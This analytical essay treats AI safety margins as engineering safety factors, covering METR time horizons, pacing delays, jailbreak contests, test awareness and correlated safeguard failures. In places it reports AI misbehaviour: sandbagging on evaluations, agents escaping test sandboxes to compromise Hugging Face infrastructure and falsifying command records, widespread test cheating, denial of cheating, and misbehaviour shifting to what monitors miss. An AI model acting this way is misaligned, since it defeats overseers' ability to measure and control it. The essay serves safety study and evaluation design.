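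Within four months there was a dispute over whether Anthropic had already reached that threshold. The company stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the condition of dramatic acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out the same week. According to the summary in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. The threshold is 2, so the estimate falls on it and the range extends well to either side. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reads the same evidence in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* as showing that Anthropic has already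 crossed the threshold. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the policy had included an alarm at, say, 1.5 times the old pace, the dispute could have started while there was still some headroom.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Measure 4.1 requires developers who sign the code to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for changes in the source of the risk, such as abilities that improve after the assessment. It must also allow for weak assessments, including poor elicitation, and for safeguards that stop working. Measure 7.2 requires developers to report the margin.

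Neither measure specifies how large the margin should be. The three allowances closely resemble partial factors: one for growth in the load, one for errors in measuring the load, and one for weakness in the structure. A building code sets a value for each of these, whereas a developer who signs the Code of Practice chooses its own. A regulator can check that the developer considered all three, but has no standard values to compare the developer's with.

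### Measuring headroom in hours

Effective compute is hard to picture and only loosely related to what a model can do. METR instead measures tasks by how long they take a person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of their successful attempts. The model tries each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length where the curve crosses 50%.

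In 2025 METR used such evidence to assess OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR (2025) concluded that GPT-5 fell short, by a reasonable margin, of the abilities needed to cause a catastrophic loss of control. It called the assessment a big step forward in judging whether a new model, or the ones soon to follow, could cause such a loss.

Nobody knows the danger level in hours, but suppose it is 40. GPT-5's original estimate then gives a headroom factor of about 17.5. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) later enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, to 214 minutes. This cuts the factor to 11.2, although the model had not changed. The new estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 117 to 480 minutes, so the factor could be anywhere from 5 to 20. Even the low end is comfortable. The margin works as it should, because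 METR's conclusion could hold despite a large measurement error.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Mythos was the first model in that range. The Decoder, a technology news site, quoted METR as placing the result "at the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks". Only 5 of the 228 tasks took 16 hours or more. Of the 31 tasks that took at least 8 hours, METR had timed people on only 5 and estimated the rest. A measurement at the top of its range can't show how much headroom is left. If a weighbridge reads up to 16 tonnes and a lorry pushes the needle to the end, the lorry could weigh 16 tonnes, a factor of 2.5 below a 40-tonne limit, or it could already be at the limit.

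OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem in June 2026. METR (2026) caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate of its ability depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
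|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. This is cautious for judging whether a model will do useful work, but less cautious for measuring headroom. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, and a lower estimate of its ability makes the headroom look larger. With a danger level of 40 hours, the first row gives a factor of 3.5, while the other two rows put the model past the limit.

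METR did not regard any of the three figures as robust. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was below the level that OpenAI calls Critical for AI self-improvement, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This inference is sensible and probably correct, but it compares the model with other recent models and does not measure how far it is below the Critical level.

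Once a model can do nearly all the tasks, smaller choices in the analysis also affect its estimated horizon. METR (2026) found that correcting one mistake in its statistical model lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Developers therefore know the rate at which headroom is shrinking much better than the amount left.

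A safety factor measured in hours can provide a lot of headroom or very little, depending on where it starts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of 10. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude for METR that the abilities most relevant to automated research are also getting harder to measure.

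### How long headroom lasts

A rope that has a factor of 4 today will have nearly the same factor next year if nobody changes the load. Headroom shrinks with each new model. If ability doubles every four months, a factor of 4 lasts eight months, because it takes two doublings to use it up. In general,

time left = doubling time × log₂(headroom factor)

The doubling time depends on which years one counts. METR found 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. These are the days that three different factors would last:

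| Headroom factor | Doubling in 196 days | Doubling in 131 days | Doubling in 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 115 | 77 | 52 |
| 4 | 392 | 262 | 178 |
| 6 | 507 | 339 | 230 |

The same formula converts measurement errors into time. The highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings. Even at the fastest rate in the table, that is more than thirteen months of progress, so the way evaluators score cheating attempts can change the estimate more than a year of progress would.

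The formula can be rearranged to give the headroom a developer needs. Suppose a company reports on its models every six months and takes three months to build stronger safeguards. Its headroom has to last nine months, which at a doubling time of four months requires a factor of 2^(9/4), or about 4.8. If the measured horizon could be too low by a factor of 2.3, the requirement rises to about 11, before any allowance for an elicitation gap. Each source of error again has its own partial factor.

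The weak point is the doubling time. If progress becomes twice as fast, the factor needed for the same nine months is squared, and 4.8 becomes 23. In Anthropic's example of a doubled pace, effective compute grows 81-fold in a year instead of 9-fold. At the slower rate, the old sixfold buffer would last almost ten months and the worst-case factor of 1.5 a little over two. At the faster rate, they would last about five months and just over one. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has already doubled, which suggests planning for the faster rates.

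### Buffers made of time

Developers can also create headroom by waiting. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of the weights, and wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. A reader replying to *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

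A six-week delay would be equivalent to a headroom factor of about 1.25 at a doubling time of 131 days, or 1.4 at 89 days, only if all progress stopped. Smaller-scale research and work at other companies continue during the delay, so the real factor is smaller. If the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by only a week, for example, the factor would be less than 1.04 at a doubling time of 131 days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay "a step in the right direction, but not far enough".

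Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a company can lose much of its lead through a delay that hardly changes when the technology arrives. Counting days also leaves out what the delay was for. If six weeks of work make the weights much harder to steal, the delay improves protection even if more capable models arrive almost on time. A Risk Report would need to show whether the work achieves that.

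Waiting before using each new model causes a longer total delay than waiting once. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in their own AI research, and Anthropic has committed to 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate the effect of such waits using the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. In that model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly behind. Gould and Bostock conclude that these waits would not gain the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide.

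Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that no American company or government could achieve this without an agreement with China. Amodei thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to make very capable models safe. On Lifland's view, even a carefully calculated buffer of a few months is far too short.

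### Should developers keep a number?

Anthropic gave up the sixfold buffer because nobody could say what size it should be. On its own, this is a weak reason to have no number. Toxicologists do not know how much more sensitive people are than rats, but they still divide the safe dose for rats by ten. Anyone who declares a model "sufficiently far" from a threshold still has some distance in mind, and stating that distance lets other people check it.

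The comparison with older fields is limited by the lack of data on AI catastrophes. Shanley could base the factor of 1.5 on aircraft with good service records, and regulators have adjusted toxicology's factors over decades, but a similar record for AI would require catastrophes that nobody wants. A number chosen in 2023 for effective compute may have little to do with how dangerous a model is in 2026, when much of the improvement comes after pretraining. People may then trust the number more than they should, as Lacasse found with slopes.

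Anthropic's experience with the three-month schedule is better evidence against fixed rules. Teams that have to run the same tests every quarter have less time to invent better ones, and a buffer is meaningless if the test is poor. But this argument only concerns how often to test and which tests to use. A company could let its testers choose the method and still commit in advance to a minimum distance below the threshold.

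Another objection is that if the least careful developer sets the pace, a careful one that stops at its buffer may lose influence without making anyone safer. This is a reason to doubt that one company will act on its buffer alone, whether the buffer is expressed as a number or as a strong argument. Competition also makes a common number more attractive, because rivals and regulators can verify a number more easily than they can agree on the strength of an argument. Anthropic warns that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

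On balance, the case for keeping a number seems stronger, provided developers state it in months. The growth rate is the most reliable part of the measurement, and developers can estimate how long their safeguards take to build. They would have to revise the figure whenever progress speeds up. They would also still need arguments for everything the number leaves out, including risks that no test has been designed to find.

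### Does headroom qualify as a safety factor?

A safety factor requires that demand not depend on the reserve. Headroom breaks this condition by design, because any that is left over is permission to train further. In 2023, Anthropic expected that if it followed its policy correctly, it would train models that "just barely pass the test" for the next level and then pause. More able models also help to build their successors, so demand may grow faster as it gets larger. The load on a rope does not behave this way, apart from the small effect of the rope's own weight.

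The headroom measured in testing also does not last. Users find new techniques that draw more capability from a model even when its weights have not changed, and someone who steals the weights can train the model further. If a model behaves differently when it is being tested, the measured headroom may never have existed.

No one can find the point of failure either. An engineer who knows the load on a rope needs only a lower bound on the rope's capacity, but headroom also requires an upper bound on the model's ability. When a model completes a task, testers know it can do it. When it fails, they learn only that it did not succeed with the tools and prompts they gave it. To test capacity, developers can pay experts to attack the safeguards, but they cannot push the attacks until a real catastrophe happens.

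A model's ability and the strength of its safeguards are not actually measured in the same unit. Ability is measured in hours or effective compute, while the strength of a safeguard depends on whether it can stop a lone user, a criminal group or a state. Capability thresholds link the two, but developers set that link by judgement and have already revised it more than once.

Headroom best meets the requirement that more reserve should mean fewer failures. With the same safeguards, a less capable model gives an attacker less help, and overstating the danger does not create new ways for the model to cause a catastrophe. This applies only to harms that require great capability, and a model far below every threshold can still misread a scan or recommend the wrong dose.

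Headroom is more like the warning time before a flood than the strength of a rope. If a town knows the river will reach the top of its embankment in eight months, it can decide whether that is long enough to build a higher one. A developer could also publish its headroom as a length of time, along with the doubling time it assumes, the allowance it makes for poor elicitation, and the safeguards it will finish before the time runs out.

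## Cases where a margin loses its meaning

A developer who publishes a certified radius, a failure probability or a headroom figure assumes that the number will still describe the model after deployment. Any of these numbers can become misleading if an attacker chooses the input, the model behaves differently in tests than in use, optimisation removes reserve that nobody measured, or backup components fail together.

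### An attacker who chooses the input

Suppose a language model gives a harmful answer to one ordinary request in a million. That figure says little about what an attacker can achieve, because:

1. Some inputs make the model fail.
2. The attacker can try many inputs and see the results.
3. Each result helps the attacker choose the next input.
4. The developer has to settle on a defence first, and the attacker chooses the input afterwards.

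A model that fails once in a million ordinary requests may still fail almost every time under attack. A safety factor requires that demand not depend on the reserve. The wind on a bridge meets this requirement because it doesn't change direction when engineers strengthen one side. An attack doesn't meet it, because an attacker who finds one weakness repaired will look for another.

In spring 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran a public contest to make AI agents break their rules. About 62,000 of the 1.8 million attempts against 22 language models, or 3.4%, succeeded (Gray Swan, 2025). The Decoder reported that every system in the contest failed, so resisting 96.6% of attacks does not show that a model has plenty in reserve.

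The best reply is that attackers have limits too. Safes are commonly rated by how many minutes they resist a skilled person with specified tools. A bank can use the rating to decide how often a guard has to walk past, though it is no guarantee that nobody can open the safe. A developer can rate a model in the same way by deciding what resources an attacker could plausibly have and measuring how much effort a successful attack takes.

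Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives figures that suit this approach. In a contest in November 2026, the hardest model to break gave way in 0.3% of attempts and the easiest in 11.4%. If every attempt had the same independent chance, the chance of at least one success would be:

| Attempts | Hardest model | Easiest model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 11.4% |
| 10 | 3% | 70% |
| 100 | 26% | almost 100% |
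| 1,000 | 95% | almost 100% |

A company that closes an account after ten suspicious requests gets a lot of protection from the first model and little from the second. But an attacker who can open 100 accounts will soon get past either model, so the company also has to make accounts hard to open.

Real attempts are not independent. Skilled attackers learn as they go, while others never succeed. Among 4,508 contestants who sent 5.7 million messages, Gray Swan found that only 1,179 ever broke a model. An attack that took one of them a week may take the next person a minute once someone has published it. 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tracker, adds that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse gradually gave way under sustained pressure. Developers therefore have to keep measuring how much effort a successful attack takes, using attackers who know the latest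 methods.

A certified radius needs no such contests, but it helps only if the chosen distance reflects what attackers can really change.

### A component that reacts to the test

A beam bends by the same amount in a test rig as in a building under the same load. A language model may be able to tell a test from real use, because tests often have tidy instructions, invented companies and files with obvious names. If it can, and if it behaves differently as a result, the test measures only its behaviour in tests. The last of the five conditions, that the reserve found in testing also exists in use, may then not hold.

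A model may behave better in a safety test than it would elsewhere. In a test of dangerous abilities, it may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose the danger level is the ability to complete 40-hour tasks, and a model can complete 20-hour tasks but deliberately fails any longer than 5 hours. Its headroom factor appears to be 8 when it is really 2. Deliberate failures are hard to count because a wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model could have given the right one.

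An expected check can strongly affect an AI agent's behaviour, as an incident in July 2026 showed. Agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their network restrictions and compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) recounts that many of the agents already had the answers they were supposed to find. They carried on because the published description of the test led them to expect a check on whether they had used the intended method. They looked for ways to defeat this check, although OpenAI's scoring program did not include one. Some agents also worked out how to falsify the actions shown in a record of their commands.

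That was one incident, but cheating in tests is common. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios with ordinary tasks and counted the runs in which the agent cheated. In the December 2026 results, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had 4.1%, according to 东方财富网, while Grok 4.7 had 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had 62.8%. Rates also varied widely among models from the same developer. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon had 8.0%, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen had 18.6%.

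Cheating also distorts measurements of ability. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks and checked every run for cheating, by hand or by machine. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. For some models, the pass rate was up to five times the rate without cheating. METR had the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol.

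A low cheating rate is harder to interpret than a high one. An agent that cheats in 62.8% of runs plainly cheats, but one that cheats in 0.8% may be honest or may hold back in scenarios that look like tests of honesty. Some cheating also goes unnoticed. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. AISI used a language model to look for cheating in the records and describes its counts as lower bounds because that monitor can miss cases.

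Would tests that the model can't recognise restore the measurement? In principle they would, and one can say how well. Mix test inputs and real inputs in equal numbers, and let a be the accuracy of the best possible method for telling them apart. Then

difference between the failure rates in tests and in use ≤ 2a − 1

A model's failure rates in disguised tests and in real use can differ only by an amount that depends on how accurately the best possible method can tell test inputs from real ones. If that accuracy is 50%, which is pure guessing, the two rates must be equal. At 55% they can differ by up to 10 percentage points. If they differed by more, one could tell the inputs apart more accurately just by watching when the model fails. Ruling out a difference of one in 10,000 requires an accuracy of at most 50.005%, and it would take hundreds of millions of trials to show that even a single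 method does no better than that. Nobody can be sure that the method they tested is the best possible one, either. Disguised tests can therefore give a good estimate of how often a model does something common, but they cannot rule out a rare and dangerous exception.

Checking real use at random is more promising, because there is no artificial input to recognise. Williams and colleagues came close to this by replaying real ChatGPT conversations. Gans and Holden's economic model supports random checks if the agent can't learn in advance which runs will be checked and can't destroy the evidence. If it can erase the records, more checking mainly leads it to hide the remaining violations better, and the developer has to reduce the gain from cheating instead, for example by giving the agent credit for stopping. Random checks also can't cover a situation that hasn't come up yet, such as a model's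 first real opportunity to copy its own weights.

### Reserve that optimisation removes

The Tacoma Narrows bridge lost its protection against flutter when its deck was made lighter, and any optimised design can lose a reserve in a similar way. A design usually has several kinds of reserve, each with a drawback, such as added weight, higher cost or lower accuracy. If designers optimise a measure that includes a reserve's drawback but not its benefit, a thorough optimiser will remove that reserve. Increasing the reserve that is measured may then not reduce failures, because the design may have become weaker in some other way.

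Control theory has a mathematical example. A controller that keeps a platform level measures the tilt and sets how hard a motor pushes. The linear-quadratic (LQ) regulator minimises a weighted total of squared errors and squared effort, assuming that everything about the system's motion can be measured. By the 1970s engineers knew that these regulators always have generous stability margins. The platform remains stable if the motor pushes half as hard as the designer assumed, or if its response lags by an extra sixth of a cycle.

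In practice, sensor readings are noisy and incomplete, so engineers add a Kalman filter, which makes the best possible estimate of the motion from them. The combination, known as LQG (linear-quadratic-Gaussian) control, is also optimal if the designer's model is correct. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) reports that it has no guaranteed margins, though it had seemed natural to expect them.

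Doyle proved this with a system that has only two variables, one input and one measurement. Let q be the weight that the designer puts on errors compared with effort, and σ the assumed strength of the random disturbances compared with the sensor noise. If the motor is really m times as strong as the designer's model says, the system can be stable only if

m < 1 + 1/(f × d), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

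As q and σ grow, f and d grow too, and the permitted error shrinks towards zero:

| q and σ | Largest tolerable excess in the motor's strength |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% |
| 100 | 0.67% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% |

Every controller in the table is optimal for its assumptions. The second becomes unstable if the motor is 1% stronger than expected, a difference an engineer could easily miss. The optimisation treated the model as exact, so it did not reward tolerance of errors in the model.

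Structures that buckle show a similar effect. A thin metal panel with ribs can buckle as a whole, or its skin can buckle between the ribs. A designer who wants the lightest panel will adjust the dimensions until both happen at the same load, because extra strength against only one seems wasteful. In the 1970s the engineers Michael Thompson and Giles Hunt warned that this is dangerous. The two kinds of buckling can reinforce each other when their loads coincide, and the panel may then collapse suddenly at a load well below the calculated one. A panel whose two buckling loads are well apart may go on carrying its load after it first buckles.

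How far a structure's strength falls below its theoretical buckling load depends on small flaws, such as a slight bend left over from manufacturing. For a common type of unstable buckling, the loss of strength grows with the two-thirds power of the flaw's size. Making the flaw 1,000 times smaller therefore reduces the loss only 100 times, so better workmanship recovers less strength than one might hope. Butler, Lillico, Hunt and colleagues compressed five optimised aluminium panels until they collapsed, and saw significant interaction between kinds of buckling in every final failure (*Experiments on interactive buckling in optimized stiffened panels*).

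A safety score can overstate a model's margin if the developer trains the model against it, or even just uses it to choose between finished models. Suppose a developer makes 100 versions of a model, all of which fail 1% of the time, and tests each on 1,000 cases. The average version fails 10 times, but by luck the best will typically fail about 3 times. If the developer releases that version with a reported failure rate of 0.3%, it will appear to have a threefold margin, but users will find that it fails as often as the others.

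Training goes further, because it changes the model's behaviour in whatever direction raises the score. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs and a monitor catches 90% of those, so the reported rate is 9%. The developer penalises the model whenever the monitor catches it. Afterwards the model misbehaves in 2% of runs, mostly in ways the monitor misses, so the monitor catches only 30% of them. The reported rate is now 0.6%, a fifteenfold improvement, although the true rate has improved only fivefold.

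Kouremetis saw a shift of this kind without any training. Telling the 22 models not to cheat, and then warning them of consequences, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the test's infrastructure, and four models cheated more under at least some of the instructions. Learning to cheat may also lead to more serious misbehaviour. 东方财富网 mentions research published by Anthropic in August that found this in models that learned to cheat in training.

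Developers need not stop optimising. Once control engineers treated the margin as a design goal, they found ways to adjust the Kalman filter that restored good margins. A panel designer can keep the two buckling loads apart by accepting a little extra weight. Similarly, the developer of a trained model can keep a second safety test out of both training and the choice between versions. The model will usually do worse on this test than on the first, and the gap shows how much of the reported reserve came from optimisation. This works for a limited time, because a developer who keeps changing the model until it passes the second test is optimising against that test too.

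### Failures in common

When one component isn't reliable enough, engineers often add another. If two detectors each miss 1% of pedestrians and their misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian 0.01% of the time. But if the second detector also misses half of the pedestrians the first one misses, the joint rate is 0.5%, 50 times as high. Reliability engineers call this shared fraction the beta factor (unrelated to the reliability index β). Adding more detectors with the same weakness would never bring the rate below 0.5%.

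Multiplying two components' failure rates gives the rate at which both fail together only if their failures are unrelated. Two networks trained on similar photographs may both miss someone in a dark coat at night. The second detector then adds to the calculated reserve but prevents few failures, so the condition that more reserve means fewer failures is only weakly met.

Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On another set, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors coincided more often when two models came from the same company, and also when both were more accurate,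 even if different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with accuracy. A developer who picks the two most accurate models to check each other may therefore pick a pair whose errors overlap unusually often.

Shared wrong answers are especially harmful in a vote, because they can win it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. Choosing the voters carefully helps a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) selected groups of five models whose writing differed most in structure, and these groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable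 groups.

Programs written separately can also fail together. In 1986 Knight and Leveson asked 27 programmers to write the same missile-defence program separately, and found that the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents writing the programs in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They ran 48 of the resulting programs on a million test cases. At least two programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with 115 expected under independence, and many of the shared failures involved difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

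Voting still helped. The average program failed 387 times, while the average group of three failed only 131 times, and about two thirds of the possible groups never failed. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports more modest results on 224 smaller problems. Voting among three or five programs achieved 43% to 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and less than 30% when one model had written all the programs.

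The most useful evidence for someone designing a safeguard comes from Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*. AI agents can delete a database or publish a password, so companies check each proposed action before it goes ahead. Yang tested fixed rules, which look for patterns in the text of the action, and language models acting as judges. On 560 actions that a safeguard should block, two typical pairs gave these results:

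| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint rate if independent | Actual joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the average logarithm of the separate miss rates. The two language models count as about 1.3 layers, and the rules with one language model count as about 2.1. The rules alone are slightly worse than a language model, but adding them to a language model helps much more than adding a second language model. Extra rules that cut the rules' separate miss rate by a fifth added nothing to a group of three judges, because the judges already caught the actions those extra rules caught.

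Some of the overlap between judges may reflect cases that any reader would find hard. Yang estimates that share at 32% to 62%, depending on the method. No attacker took part, and someone who knows the rules could write a harmful action that matches none of them. The rules missed 52.9% of actions from fields they were not written for.

Developers can check for overlapping misses by testing the components together, and a test of 1,000 cases can reveal a serious overlap. A joint miss rate of 0.5% would produce about five joint misses in that test, while a rate of 0.01% would most likely produce none. Confirming a rate as low as 0.01% would take about 30,000 cases without a joint miss.

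### Small, unknown and undefined margins

People use "we can't rely on the margin" for three different situations, and each calls for a different response.

A margin is small when capacity and demand are both known and lie close together. Doyle's controller with a tolerance of 0.67% has a small margin. An engineer can state it, compare it with the accuracy of the motor and redesign the controller if the margin isn't enough.

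A margin is unknown when it has a value that nobody has found. A model that deliberately underperforms on a test can still do tasks up to some length, so its headroom exists even though the test gives the wrong figure. Two detectors have a joint miss rate even if no one has tested them together. Better measurement helps in both cases. Until it is available, the safe course is to assume a low value, as toxicologists do.

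A margin is undefined when no one has specified the demand, the unit or what counts as failure. More data won't help, because there is no value to find. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) gives an example from safeguards around language models. Calculating how often two safeguards fail together requires giving them the same inputs. If the attacker prepares a separate input for each, there is no common set of cases, so the usual measure of overlap loses its original meaning, and dividing it by ten does not make it a cautious estimate.

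If an attacker with many accounts can make unlimited attempts, the margin is undefined. If the developer can limit the attacker to 1,000 attempts, the margin has an unknown value that a contest can estimate. At a success rate of 0.3% per attempt, a break takes 333 attempts on average, so the safety factor is 333 divided by 1,000, or about 0.33, and the safeguard is too weak. If the developer can cut the limit to 10 attempts, the factor rises to about 33, though the attacker still has a 3% chance of a break.
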